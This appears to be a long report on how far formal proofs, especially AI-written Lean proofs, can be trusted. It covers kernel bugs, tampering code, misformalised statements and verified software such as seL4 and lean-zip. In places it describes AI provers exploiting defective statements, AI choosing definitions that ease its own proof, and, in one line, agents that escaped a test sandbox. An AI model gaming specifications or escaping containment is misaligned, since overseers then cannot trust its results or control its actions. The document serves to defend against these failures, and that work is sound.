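De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it, but only for users who keep every checker current. That seems right, and a recipient can also make the adversary's job harder by choosing the checkers after receiving the proof, or by adding a private one that the adversary can't study. A recipient who isn't in a hurry can also check the proof again in a year, when people will have found more of the bugs.

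### Many kernels or small ones

De Moura and Paulson draw different lessons from this. De Moura wants more kernels, all of them open. Lean's slides of June 2026 summarise the argument that anybody can write a kernel and submit it to the Arena, and that when two kernels disagree, this exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone. After the Collatz case, the organisation that develops Lean promised to pay for more testing and more independent implementations.

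Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves a proof of `False` that official Lean kernels up to version 4.33.0 accepted. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a rule for reasoning about its values by induction. To save time, it also stores which expressions it has already found equal. An error in how it stored them could make it produce different results at different stages, and this made the generated rule wrong. When an affected kernel reloaded the finished proof and checked it again, it generated the same wrong rule and accepted the proof. Kernels that generate the rule by their own methods rejected it.

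The new kernels have had many bugs of their own. An earlier version of nanoda was meant to compare the induction rules in a file with the rules it had generated, but it compared one set with itself, so the check always passed. If all checkers have to agree, a bug like this does no harm as long as at least one of them is right. But a single faulty checker can then also block a correct proof. For example, lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid proofs, including a very large one named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

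Paulson would rather have less in the kernel. The code for nested inductive types, generated induction rules and termination checks is complicated, and both the Collatz error in Lean's kernel and the gap in Rocq's guard checker were in such code. The kernels of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL have none of it. When a user defines a data type, a program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler objects that the logic already has, and proves the induction rule as a theorem. If that program contains a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message, just as with a faulty tactic.

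This takes more work, as Paulson acknowledges. Defenders of Lean and Rocq favor the larger kernel because they want proofs that other programs can store and recheck, and a system that can run definitions as programs. If every computation step had to go through a handful of basic rules, the stored proofs would become enormous.

A small kernel doesn't guarantee that a proof checker is sound. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's checks on new definitions had let through a circular combination that led to a contradiction. Someone who has to judge proofs by an untrusted AI can want both a simpler logic and more independent kernels, because a simpler logic would make such kernels easier to write. But so many proofs now depend on Lean's logic that its developers can't easily simplify it, so the option still open to them is to write more kernels.

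### Why a file that compiles isn't enough

People often report that a proof "compiles in Lean". For an honest author that is good evidence. But compiling means only that Lean processed the file without an error, and the following file compiles too:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem anything_goes (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd shortcut (by decide)
```

The kernel worked correctly here. It checked that `anything_goes` follows from the axioms, but one of them, `shortcut`, is false. Someone reading a file of several million lines would almost certainly miss that axiom, but the command `#print axioms anything_goes` would list it.

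Trail of Bits's bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a subtler case. A tactic called `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code, and lists the assumption that the result is correct as an extra axiom. Because of an error in Lean's runtime, the compiled code gave an answer that contradicted Lean's own definition. Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry besides the three standard ones. Such a proof mixes up two questions that ammkrn separates: what one has to trust to believe a Lean proof, and what one has to trust to rely on a compiled Lean program.

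A file can mislead in other ways. It can contain a `sorry`, for which Lean gives only a warning. It can redefine a word in the statement, so that a theorem named `server_is_safe` has the expected wording but `Safe` applies to everything. Code that runs while the file compiles may tamper with Lean's records and enter a theorem that the kernel never checked. The printed list of axioms does not help detect this tampering, because the same compromised process prints it.

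So the claim worth checking is a stronger one: an untampered kernel accepts a proof of this particular statement from these particular axioms.

### Tools for untrusted proofs

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, checks that stronger claim. A person writes a reference file with the statement of the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then does roughly the following:

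1. It compiles the untrusted solution in a sandbox.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain data file, which can't run code.
3. It compares the theorem with the reference, including every definition that the statement depends on. A redefined `Safe` fails here.
4. It rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom that isn't on the list.
5. It passes the exported proof to a fresh copy of the kernel and, if the user wants, to nanoda as well.

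SafeVerify, which Adamczewski used in the test on open conjectures, makes similar checks, but it reads Lean's compiled files rather than a plain export. It therefore relies on Lean to load those files safely, and it leaves users to set up their own sandbox, as Adamczewski did with three containers.

AXLE, from the company behind AxiomProver, is an online service that compares a submitted proof with a separately supplied statement and checks for forbidden axioms. It is convenient for developers testing thousands of attempts. Anyone who uses the hosted version also has to trust the company's computers and the software they run.

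None of these tools can be more reliable than the kernels they call. A comparison of four false proofs from 2026 shows which layer catches which errors.

| False proof | What let it through | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' Fermat proof | Compiled code disagreed with Lean's definitions | The list of permitted axioms |
| Hulin's, July | A malicious program misled the kernel from within the same process | A fresh kernel in a clean process |
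| Kumar's Collatz disproof, July | The kernel skipped part of a definition | A current version of nanoda |
| The faulty induction rule | The kernel's memory of earlier comparisons was unreliable | A kernel that generates the rule independently |

The last two are the worrying ones. According to Lean's notes, Comparator alone, with the official kernel of the time, would have accepted the Collatz disproof. Rechecking in a clean process protects against tampering, but it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. The developers have since repaired both errors, and Lean Kernel Arena keeps a test for each. In its *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which comes from the Collatz case, an old official kernel still accepts the bad proof and the current one rejects it. Such tests stop old errors from coming back but are less useful against an error that nobody has reported yet.

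All three tools also take the reference statement as given. If the person who wrote it made a mistake, the tools will confirm a proof of the wrong statement.

### Checkers that have been proved correct

Testing can't establish that a kernel rejects every invalid proof, but a kernel is a fairly small program with an exact purpose, which makes it a good candidate for a formal proof of its correctness. Researchers have tried to produce one for several systems.

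Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover in the style of ACL2, as a series of checkers. The lowest accepts only very small steps and is simple enough for a person to read. Each higher checker accepts bigger steps and comes with a proof, checked by the one below, that anything it accepts can also be proved in small steps. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa accepts only true theorems. Their proof covers the x86 machine code that runs Milawa, including the Lisp system underneath, which is many times more complicated than the lowest checker.

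Candle does something similar for HOL Light. Its kernel runs on CakeML, a version of the ML language whose compiler has a correctness proof. A combined proof, again in HOL4, shows that every theorem the running machine code produces is true according to the standard meaning of the logic. Ramana Kumar, who published the Collatz disproof, co-authored Candle.

Only HOL4's own kernel checks HOL4, but this is less circular than it looks. Candle could accept a false theorem despite its correctness proof only if Candle had an error and HOL4 had another that happened to hide it. The proofs also assume that the mathematical description of the processor is right, that the hardware behaves accordingly, and that the operating system doesn't interfere.

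Candle's proof also assumes that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove. It needs this assumption because proving that a logic's checker never accepts `False`, without an extra assumption, would show that the logic is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof within the same logic.

MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) contains a type checker for most of Rocq's core language, with a proof in Rocq that it is correct. The proof needs the extra assumption that every computation in the logic terminates. The project also takes the guard checker as given and leaves out some features, such as the module system. Users usually translate the verified checker into OCaml to run it, so they have to trust that translation and the OCaml compiler. Unlike the proofs for Milawa and Candle, MetaRocq's proof does not extend to machine code.

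In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro describes lean4lean, a checker for Lean that he wrote in Lean so that he could prove things about it. He has formalized Lean's type theory and proved parts of the kernel correct. This work led him to a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

In both projects, errors later appeared in the unproved parts. VulnCheck's error was in Rocq's guard checker, which MetaRocq assumes is correct. The Collatz error was in the handling of inductive types, and lean4lean had it too, so the finished proofs can't have covered that code. This is to be expected, because the parts that are hardest to prove correct are also the hardest to program. Knowing that a checker is partly verified therefore tells us little about how well it will withstand an adversary, who can exploit errors in the unverified part.

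Carneiro's other project, Metamath Zero, avoids the difficulty by making the checker's job as simple as possible. Its proofs contain so much detail that the checker can read through them once without searching, and it checks a large library of set theory in under 200 milliseconds. Carneiro intended to prove in Metamath Zero itself that the checker is correct, down to the binary program, and then use it to check other systems. His published work contains the formal specifications and much of the groundwork, but not the complete proof.

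Milawa and Candle have the strongest guarantees of the five, but neither can read a Lean proof. Someone would first have to translate the proof into a weaker logic, which would not be possible for every Lean theorem. The large proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026, of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Navier–Stokes blowup and the Riemann hypothesis, are all in Lean.

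## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim its author intended. Even if its proof is correct and every checker accepts it, the proof doesn't support the intended claim.

Suppose a team wants a verified program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down the requirement that the output is in ascending order. This program meets it:

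```lean
def mySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ascending (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns the empty list, which is in ascending order because it has no two items to be out of order. The team could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0] would still pass. If the team also requires every item of the input to appear in the output, [1, 1, 3] passes. The team needs to require that each item occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with ascending order, this leaves [1, 3, 3] as the only possible output.

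No kernel could have caught the mistake in the first version, because the file doesn't record what the team meant to prove. Another team may want exactly the theorem above, as a small step towards something else, and would submit the same text. The kernel has to give both teams the same result, although only one of them has made a mistake.

An AI can exploit such a gap without bad intentions. A search that accepts any proof tends to find the easiest one, and if the statement has a defect, the easiest proof often relies on it.

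### Values that nobody intended

Lean's functions have to return a result for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but Mathlib sets it to 0, and for natural numbers Lean makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. These conventions save users from proving at every division that the divisor isn't zero. They don't make the logic inconsistent, because the rule for cancelling a factor still requires the factor to be nonzero.

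*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives an example from system identification, which estimates a system's parameters from measurements. If a measured output y equals φθ, where φ is known and θ isn't, the natural estimate of θ is y/φ. When φ = 0, Lean computes this estimate as 0/0 = 0, whatever θ is. The theorem that the estimate equals θ is therefore false in Lean unless the condition φ ≠ 0 is added. The convention was useful here because it exposed a hidden condition.

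A default value for an undefined expression does harm when it satisfies the claim. Suppose an operator promises that a server's average response time is below 100 milliseconds, and the formal statement defines the average as the total time divided by the number of requests answered. In a prover that sets 0/0 to 0, a server that never answers has an average of 0 and meets the formal statement.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis allows for this problem:

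```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Mathlib has to give it one, and the last condition keeps this invented value out of the hypothesis. (The value is about −0.98, so as it happens the condition makes no difference.)

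### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A warehouse wants an alarm that rings whenever demand exceeds stock. Someone writes the shortage as "stock − demand < 0", with both as natural numbers, and Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem alarm_rings (stock demand : Nat) (alarm : Prop)
    (short : stock - demand < 0) : alarm :=
  absurd short (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

Subtraction of natural numbers never gives a result below 0, so the assumption `short` can't hold, and everything follows from it. `alarm` could be any proposition, including "the alarm stays silent", so the theorem gives no information about the alarm. A reader may spot the mistake when there is only one assumption, but among forty assumptions about a network or a chemical plant, two can contradict each other without anyone noticing, and any conclusion can then be proved.

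A definition can also be so strict that almost nothing meets it. Mathematicians often check whether a function solves an equation by multiplying both sides by each possible test function and comparing the integrals. A test function must be smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times, and zero outside some bounded interval. Mathlib writes ∞ for smoothness and ω for a stronger property, being analytic. But an analytic function on the real line that is zero on some interval is zero everywhere. If someone writes ω instead of ∞, the only remaining test function is the zero function, so both integrals are always 0 and every candidate counts as a solution.

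### Conditions missing from the original

Sometimes the translation is faithful and the text is wrong. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification. It concerns a disturbance v(t) that is a weighted sum of past random noise,

v(t) = h(0)e(t) + h(1)e(t − 1) + h(2)e(t − 2) + …,

and says that, under conditions on the weights, a similar sum over past values of v recovers the noise e(t). The proof changes the order of two infinite summations without comment.

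Swapping the order of two infinite sums isn't always allowed. Take an infinite table with 1 in every diagonal cell, −1 in the cell to its right, and 0 elsewhere. Each row adds up to 0, so adding row by row gives 0. The first column adds up to 1 and all the others to 0, so adding column by column gives 1.

Lean doesn't accept the change of order without a proof that it is valid, and Mejari and colleagues found that the lemma needs one more condition. The lemma holds as printed if the noise is bounded. For the noise the book assumes, which is random with finite variance, it holds with probability 1 but not for every possible sequence, and they give a counterexample. They could therefore repair the statement by adding the assumption that the noise is bounded, or by claiming only that the result holds with probability 1.

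This error was found because it made the lemma false, so the proof got stuck. When a missing condition makes a statement easier to prove, there's no such warning.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website where Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's questions. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, wrote that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer by the minute, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on Lean's public forum, Kevin Buzzard first wanted confirmation that the formal statement was right and that the answer wasn't already in the literature. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had asked two versions of it, and Aristotle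 had solved the easier one.

In the easier version, you pick some bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and add up powers of them, using each power of each base at most once. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Brown's criterion settles it. Arrange the available numbers in order of size. If each is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of some of them. This works because once you can make everything up to S, a new number N ≤ S + 1 lets you make everything up to S + N. Now let N be the next power in the list for 3, 4 and 7. The earlier powers of 3 add up to at least (N − 1)/2, because 1 + 3 + … + 3ᵐ⁻¹ = (3ᵐ − 1)/2 and the next power of 3, 3ᵐ, is at least N. Similarly,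 the earlier powers of 4 add up to at least (N − 1)/3 and those of 7 to at least (N − 1)/6. The total is at least N − 1, as the criterion requires.

The harder version does not allow 1 as a power. This removes three 1s from the list, so the argument guarantees a total of only N − 4 and fails.

Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the wording on the website, and even slightly stronger. So the translation was probably fine. Mindplex also quotes Terence Tao, who thinks Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found the short proof. Bloom considers it possible that Erdős meant the harder version and miswrote it in two problem collections from 1997, but he calls this speculation. He compares the solved version to a mathematics competition problem. He doubts that anyone thought seriously about the problem during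 the nearly thirty years it was open.

Problem 728 had a similar gap. It asks whether a! · b! can divide n! · (a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than a fixed multiple of log n. If a = n, both products are n! · b!, so the answer is trivially yes. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together proved a version that excludes such solutions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates their Lean proof into ordinary mathematics.

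### Questions with more than one meaning

Even a careful translator can't faithfully formalize an ambiguous question. Google DeepMind ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and the agent resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. For one of the others the agent proved only a variant, and for another it proved only two of three parts.

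The seventh, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the proportion of numbers up to n belonging to the set approaches as n grows. This proportion may never settle on a value. For example, one ninth of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, but five ninths of those up to 1,999 do, and the proportion keeps swinging between roughly these two values forever. The set of numbers beginning with 1 therefore has an upper density of 5/9, a lower density of 1/9 and no exact density. The agent disproved the claim in the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

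A verdict of "disproved" can also mislead when the formal statement combines two claims. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that every n above 2 has at least one pair, and he also conjectured which numbers have exactly one. The formal statement joined these claims with "and", so refuting either one disproves the whole statement. The earlier counterexample at n = 51,156 refuted only the second claim. The verdict is correct, but every n above 2 may still have a pair.

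The most expensive proof that Adamczewski lists, at $130, concerns a sequence defined by a ratio of factorials. According to a model-written summary, the proof assumes that the ratio is always a whole number, which is a conjecture. The theorem is valid, but anyone who uses it needs to know about that condition.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Autoformalisation is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs. Its error rate is hard to measure because a person has to judge each translation, and the translations that are easiest to judge are also the least likely to be wrong.

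People posed the conjectures in OEIS Open, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. The translation should be fairly easy, since most of the conjectures involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. People at DeepMind reviewed the 44 statements that their own system had resolved and found no misformalisation. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 7% of such statements were wrong, a sample of 44 would still contain no wrong ones about 4% of the time. The error rate could therefore be several per cent, even if the reviewers noticed every error in the sample.

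Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147 of the conjectures, at least 103 of which were not among the 44. Adamczewski used the statements without further validation. Comparator exposed five defective statements, but all five had the same kind of defect, one that a program can detect, so the count is not an estimate of how many statements have the wrong meaning.

Misformalised statements are probably more common among solved problems than in the whole set, because they are often easier to prove or disprove. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the statements are wrong, and a model resolves 90% of the wrong ones but only 27% of the correct ones. It then resolves about 30% overall, close to what Opus 4.8 achieved. The wrong statements it resolves make up 4.5% of the whole set, but about 15% of everything it resolves. The example shows why reviewers should start with the statements that an AI has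 solved.

For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of 68 formal statements from a public library of conjectures and generated the other 18 by autoformalisation. Bloom compared each of the 18 with the original problem. Where a problem had several readings, he chose the one closest to its spirit, usually the hardest. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Most of the difference from OEIS Open must be due to the difficulty of the problems, because Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting ones.

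### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

The same question applies on a larger scale to the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems. The press counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families at the time of release, and OpenAI counted 719 on 9 October, according to Kang and Kim. Many, but not all, have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could have problems.

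The catalogue of Lean versions listed its review status as "unchecked" on that date. Kang and Kim therefore think the remaining risk is mainly in the definitions. One file states that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. Lean can confirm that this statement follows from the axioms, but people have to read the file to find out whether its zeta function and its region are the ones number theorists mean. In this case the Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, implies the intended claim, so that claim is true even if the file's definitions are wrong. For most of the other manuscripts, no separate theorem confirms the intended claim.

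A smaller release in August was easier to review. It covered ten advances, and its catalogue listed twelve main results, each with its exact theorem name, its file and the axioms it uses. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, someone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The catalogue gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so other AI agents had looked at the results, but peer review had not yet begun.

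At half a day each, comparing all 719 manuscripts with their formal statements would take one expert about 360 working days, or a year and a half. In practice it would take many experts, because the manuscripts belong to different fields.

### Ways to check a statement

The most direct method is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it depends on. A program can list those definitions and leave out the ones that occur only in the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the expert then has to read only a statement about natural numbers, addition and powers, rather than 13 million lines. For other statements, the definitions may not exist yet. Buzzard pointed out in 2025 that Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal, and Mathlib defined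 the curves but neither quantity.

Sometimes the best way to understand a definition is to look at what has been proved about it. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is rather technical, but the library also contains proofs that the function equals the familiar series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s has real part greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these properties determine the function everywhere except at s = 1, so a mathematician who knows this doesn't need to read the definition. This method works best for well-known objects, because there may be no list of properties that everyone expects a new concept to have.

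Simple examples catch cruder mistakes. Running the first version of the sorting program on [3, 1, 3] would have exposed its mistake. For a theorem with assumptions, the useful test is to construct an object that satisfies all of them, which proves that they don't contradict each other. The warehouse theorem would have failed this test, because no stock and demand meet its assumption. It helps to find an interesting object, because the zero function would pass the test in the example with analytic functions.

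A surprisingly short proof is another warning sign. In the thread on problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested testing an AI on a whole library of formal conjectures and reporting which statements were misformalised, along with the AI's successes and failures. A good prover can therefore also reveal defective statements, provided that someone checks the easy successes instead of only counting them.

Two people or two models can also formalise the same claim independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. They should do this before anyone has proved either version, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, so once both versions have proofs, their equivalence is no evidence that they mean the same thing. It's more informative to compare the definitions, for example by proving that both versions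 of "safe" apply to exactly the same programs. As with Amazon's repeated translations, though, this method misses any error that both versions share.

A language model can review a formal statement by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This takes little effort and catches many mistakes. Its main weakness is that a reviewer similar to the translator that wrote the formal statement may overlook the same missing word. Gusev and Bernal Neira regard how much of the reviewing agents can take over, and how often they err, as an open research question with only early results.

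Some mathematicians write the formal statement themselves, even when an AI writes the proof. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", as Tao put it in a post that FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes. The whole formalisation took two to three hours.

### When AI also writes the definitions

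Alexeev's precaution works if the statement uses only familiar terms. But AI systems now also write new definitions, and people may not be able to review them all.

On the optimistic view, people can check that a formal statement says what was meant, because they have much less to read than before. The 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis end in a four-line statement, and mathematicians had settled its wording before the proof existed. As a shared library gains definitions, each new result needs to add fewer of its own. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* describes an attempt to build such a library, supported by the organisation that develops Lean. AI systems write all of its content, but people direct and review the roadmaps, and the contributions go through adversarial review.

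Refereeing proofs written in ordinary language also takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Unlike a proof checker, they could judge whether an answer addressed the intended question, but they would have to repeat this work for every new system.

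One reason for pessimism is that review was already falling behind in 2026. In a few weeks, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced work that the two researchers expected to spend months reviewing. When they wrote in September, the review of the Navier–Stokes result, which included checking its formal statement against the mathematical claim, was still unfinished, although it was the most closely watched proof of the year. Fewer people will look at the 500th manuscript in a catalogue. If its statement depends on thirty new definitions, each built on others, a reader may understand every line and still miss what the definitions imply together.

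Each answer is right for a different kind of statement. If people had already formalised a conjecture, review is nearly finished before the AI starts. If the AI supplies the definitions, reviewers have more to read with every result, and the AI has an incentive to choose definitions that make its proof easier. People can remove this conflict of interest by fixing the statement and its definitions before the search for a proof begins, and by treating any later change as a new statement that needs its own review.

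## Proofs about running software and neural networks

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of the program. Someone has to define what each instruction does to the computer's memory, write a specification and prove that the model meets it. The proof also needs assumptions about whatever the model leaves out, such as the compiler, the hardware and the inputs.

For example, programs that search sorted lists often need the midpoint between two positions, a and b, and compute it as (a + b)/2, rounded down. The specification might be that the result lies between a and b. For ordinary whole numbers, this is easy to prove in Lean:

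```lean
theorem mid_between (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    a ≤ (a + b) / 2 ∧ (a + b) / 2 ≤ b := by
  constructor <;> omega
```

But many programs store positions as 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, the sum typically wraps around to −294,967,296, and the program returns −147,483,648. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that numbers can be any size. An attempt to prove the same claim using a model of 32-bit arithmetic would fail and expose the error. The programmer could then write a + (b − a)/2 instead.

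In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that his search routine in Java's standard library had contained this error for about nine years. A well-known textbook by Jon Bentley had the same error, even though it included a proof that the method was correct.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, used Isabelle to prove that about 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. The specification defines the possible results of every request that a program can make to the kernel.

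They proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. To make the proof manageable, they added an intermediate specification that contains the kernel's data structures and algorithms. They proved separately that this intermediate specification conforms to the original one and that the C code conforms to the intermediate one. As long as the assumptions hold, it follows that the kernel never crashes, never overruns a buffer and always finishes handling a request. Later proofs showed that programs can't read or change data without permission.

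| What the 2009 proof assumed | Why the assumption matters |
|---|---|
| The C compiler is correct | A compiler error could change what the kernel does. Later work removed this assumption for some processors by checking the machine code against the C |
| About 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code are correct | They manage the processor directly, and the proof about the C code doesn't cover them |
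| The processor and memory behave as modelled | A hardware fault can change data that no program is allowed to change |
| Devices don't write to the kernel's memory | Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor |

The proofs about reading data don't cover timing. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which recover secret data by measuring how long a processor takes to access memory. A proof can't rule out such a leak if its model doesn't include time.

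Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Roughly 11 of those were specific to the seL4 proof, and the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The finished proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. The work also uncovered more than 140 errors in the C code.

### Errors that the proofs didn't cover

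In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems. A distributed system is a group of computers that provide one service together, even when some of them fail.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and the disk | 11 | A crash while a server was saving its state could lose data |
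| The specification | 3 | A specification failed to guarantee that each request runs exactly once |
| The verification tools | 2 | A tool reported success after the solver it relied on had crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocols are hard to get right, and the developers had proved these correct. The proofs had therefore worked, but users could still lose data. Sixteen bugs are too few to show how errors are distributed in verified software generally, but all of them were in places where a proof depends on something it doesn't cover.

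Compilers show the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler whose main parts come with a Coq proof that the compiled code behaves like the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since different outputs from a valid program mean that at least one compiler is wrong.

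Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. In CompCert they found errors in the front end, which had not been proved correct, and an error in the formal model of the processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor allows only 16 bits there, so the number can't be below −32,768. The model omitted this limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction. After the front end was repaired, they found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code in six processor-years of testing.

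#### lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes Kiran Gopinathan's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The agents had proved in Lean that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early.

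The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any cause a failure. In about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two flaws.

One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold. This is the midpoint error again, in code that the proofs about lean-zip assumed to be correct. When Gopinathan published, the error affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

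The other flaw let a 156-byte file crash the program. The file's stated size was several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file. The part of lean-zip that reads the stated size had no specification and no theorems.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing couldn't have prevented this even if it had covered the whole program. It applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produces, and an attacker will send some other file. A program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. For security, the specification has to define what the program does with malformed input.

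The theorems may not be the main reason lean-zip's code has no memory errors, because Lean prevents many such errors in any program written in it, verified or not. A better test of the theorems would be to check for wrong output and compare lean-zip with a similar, unverified Lean program.

### The model and the deployed system

Developers usually have to decide which parts of a system to model. StarkWare's S-two system encodes a program's run as a large collection of polynomial equations to certify that the program has run to completion. Avigad and colleagues proved in Lean that if these equations have a solution, the program can run from its agreed starting state to its final one, apart from a tiny probability of error.

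Avigad and colleagues couldn't work from the equations directly, because there were too many and the list didn't show why they guarantee a correct run. The reasons were in the code that generates the equations, so they rewrote the relevant parts of that code in Lean. They verified the equations and messages of each component, where they thought subtle errors were most likely. They assumed that the code that gathers the messages from all the components is correct, and included this assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem. Readers can therefore see what is still unproved, but they have to compare the Lean version with the production code to know that the two agree.

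A model can also leave out something nobody thought of. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's tests before the July attack on Hugging Face treated the package registry only as a way to download software, but the deployed version could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof about a model in which the registry only downloads software would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

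Verification therefore doesn't replace testing of the deployed system. Fuzzing found the flaw in Lean's runtime, which no proof about lean-zip could have revealed.

### The cost of verified software now

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one person can now verify parts of a whole computer system in weeks. Using ordinary consumer subscriptions, Hickey directed five AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design in five weeks. He submitted the processor design for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey concentrated on what the theorems should state, and the agents had to write simpler versions of each statement and prove that these follow from the original.

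The chip is much less completely verified than the software. The first submitted design had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Lean code that the kernel had checked produced 288 of them, and the other 614 came from code that the agents wrote in a hardware language. Lean also couldn't check every step from the design to the circuit, so Hickey used SAT solvers to confirm that successive versions were equivalent.

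Hickey reported this single case himself, and he has specialised in formal methods for decades. His system is also much simpler than seL4, so his five weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. But the results fit with lean-zip and the large mathematical proofs of 2026, and proofs that take less work make it practical to verify more of the unproved code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

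### What neural network verifiers prove

A neural network is also a program, and a short one if we don't count its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds up the results and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Suppose a tiny network takes one input, x, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

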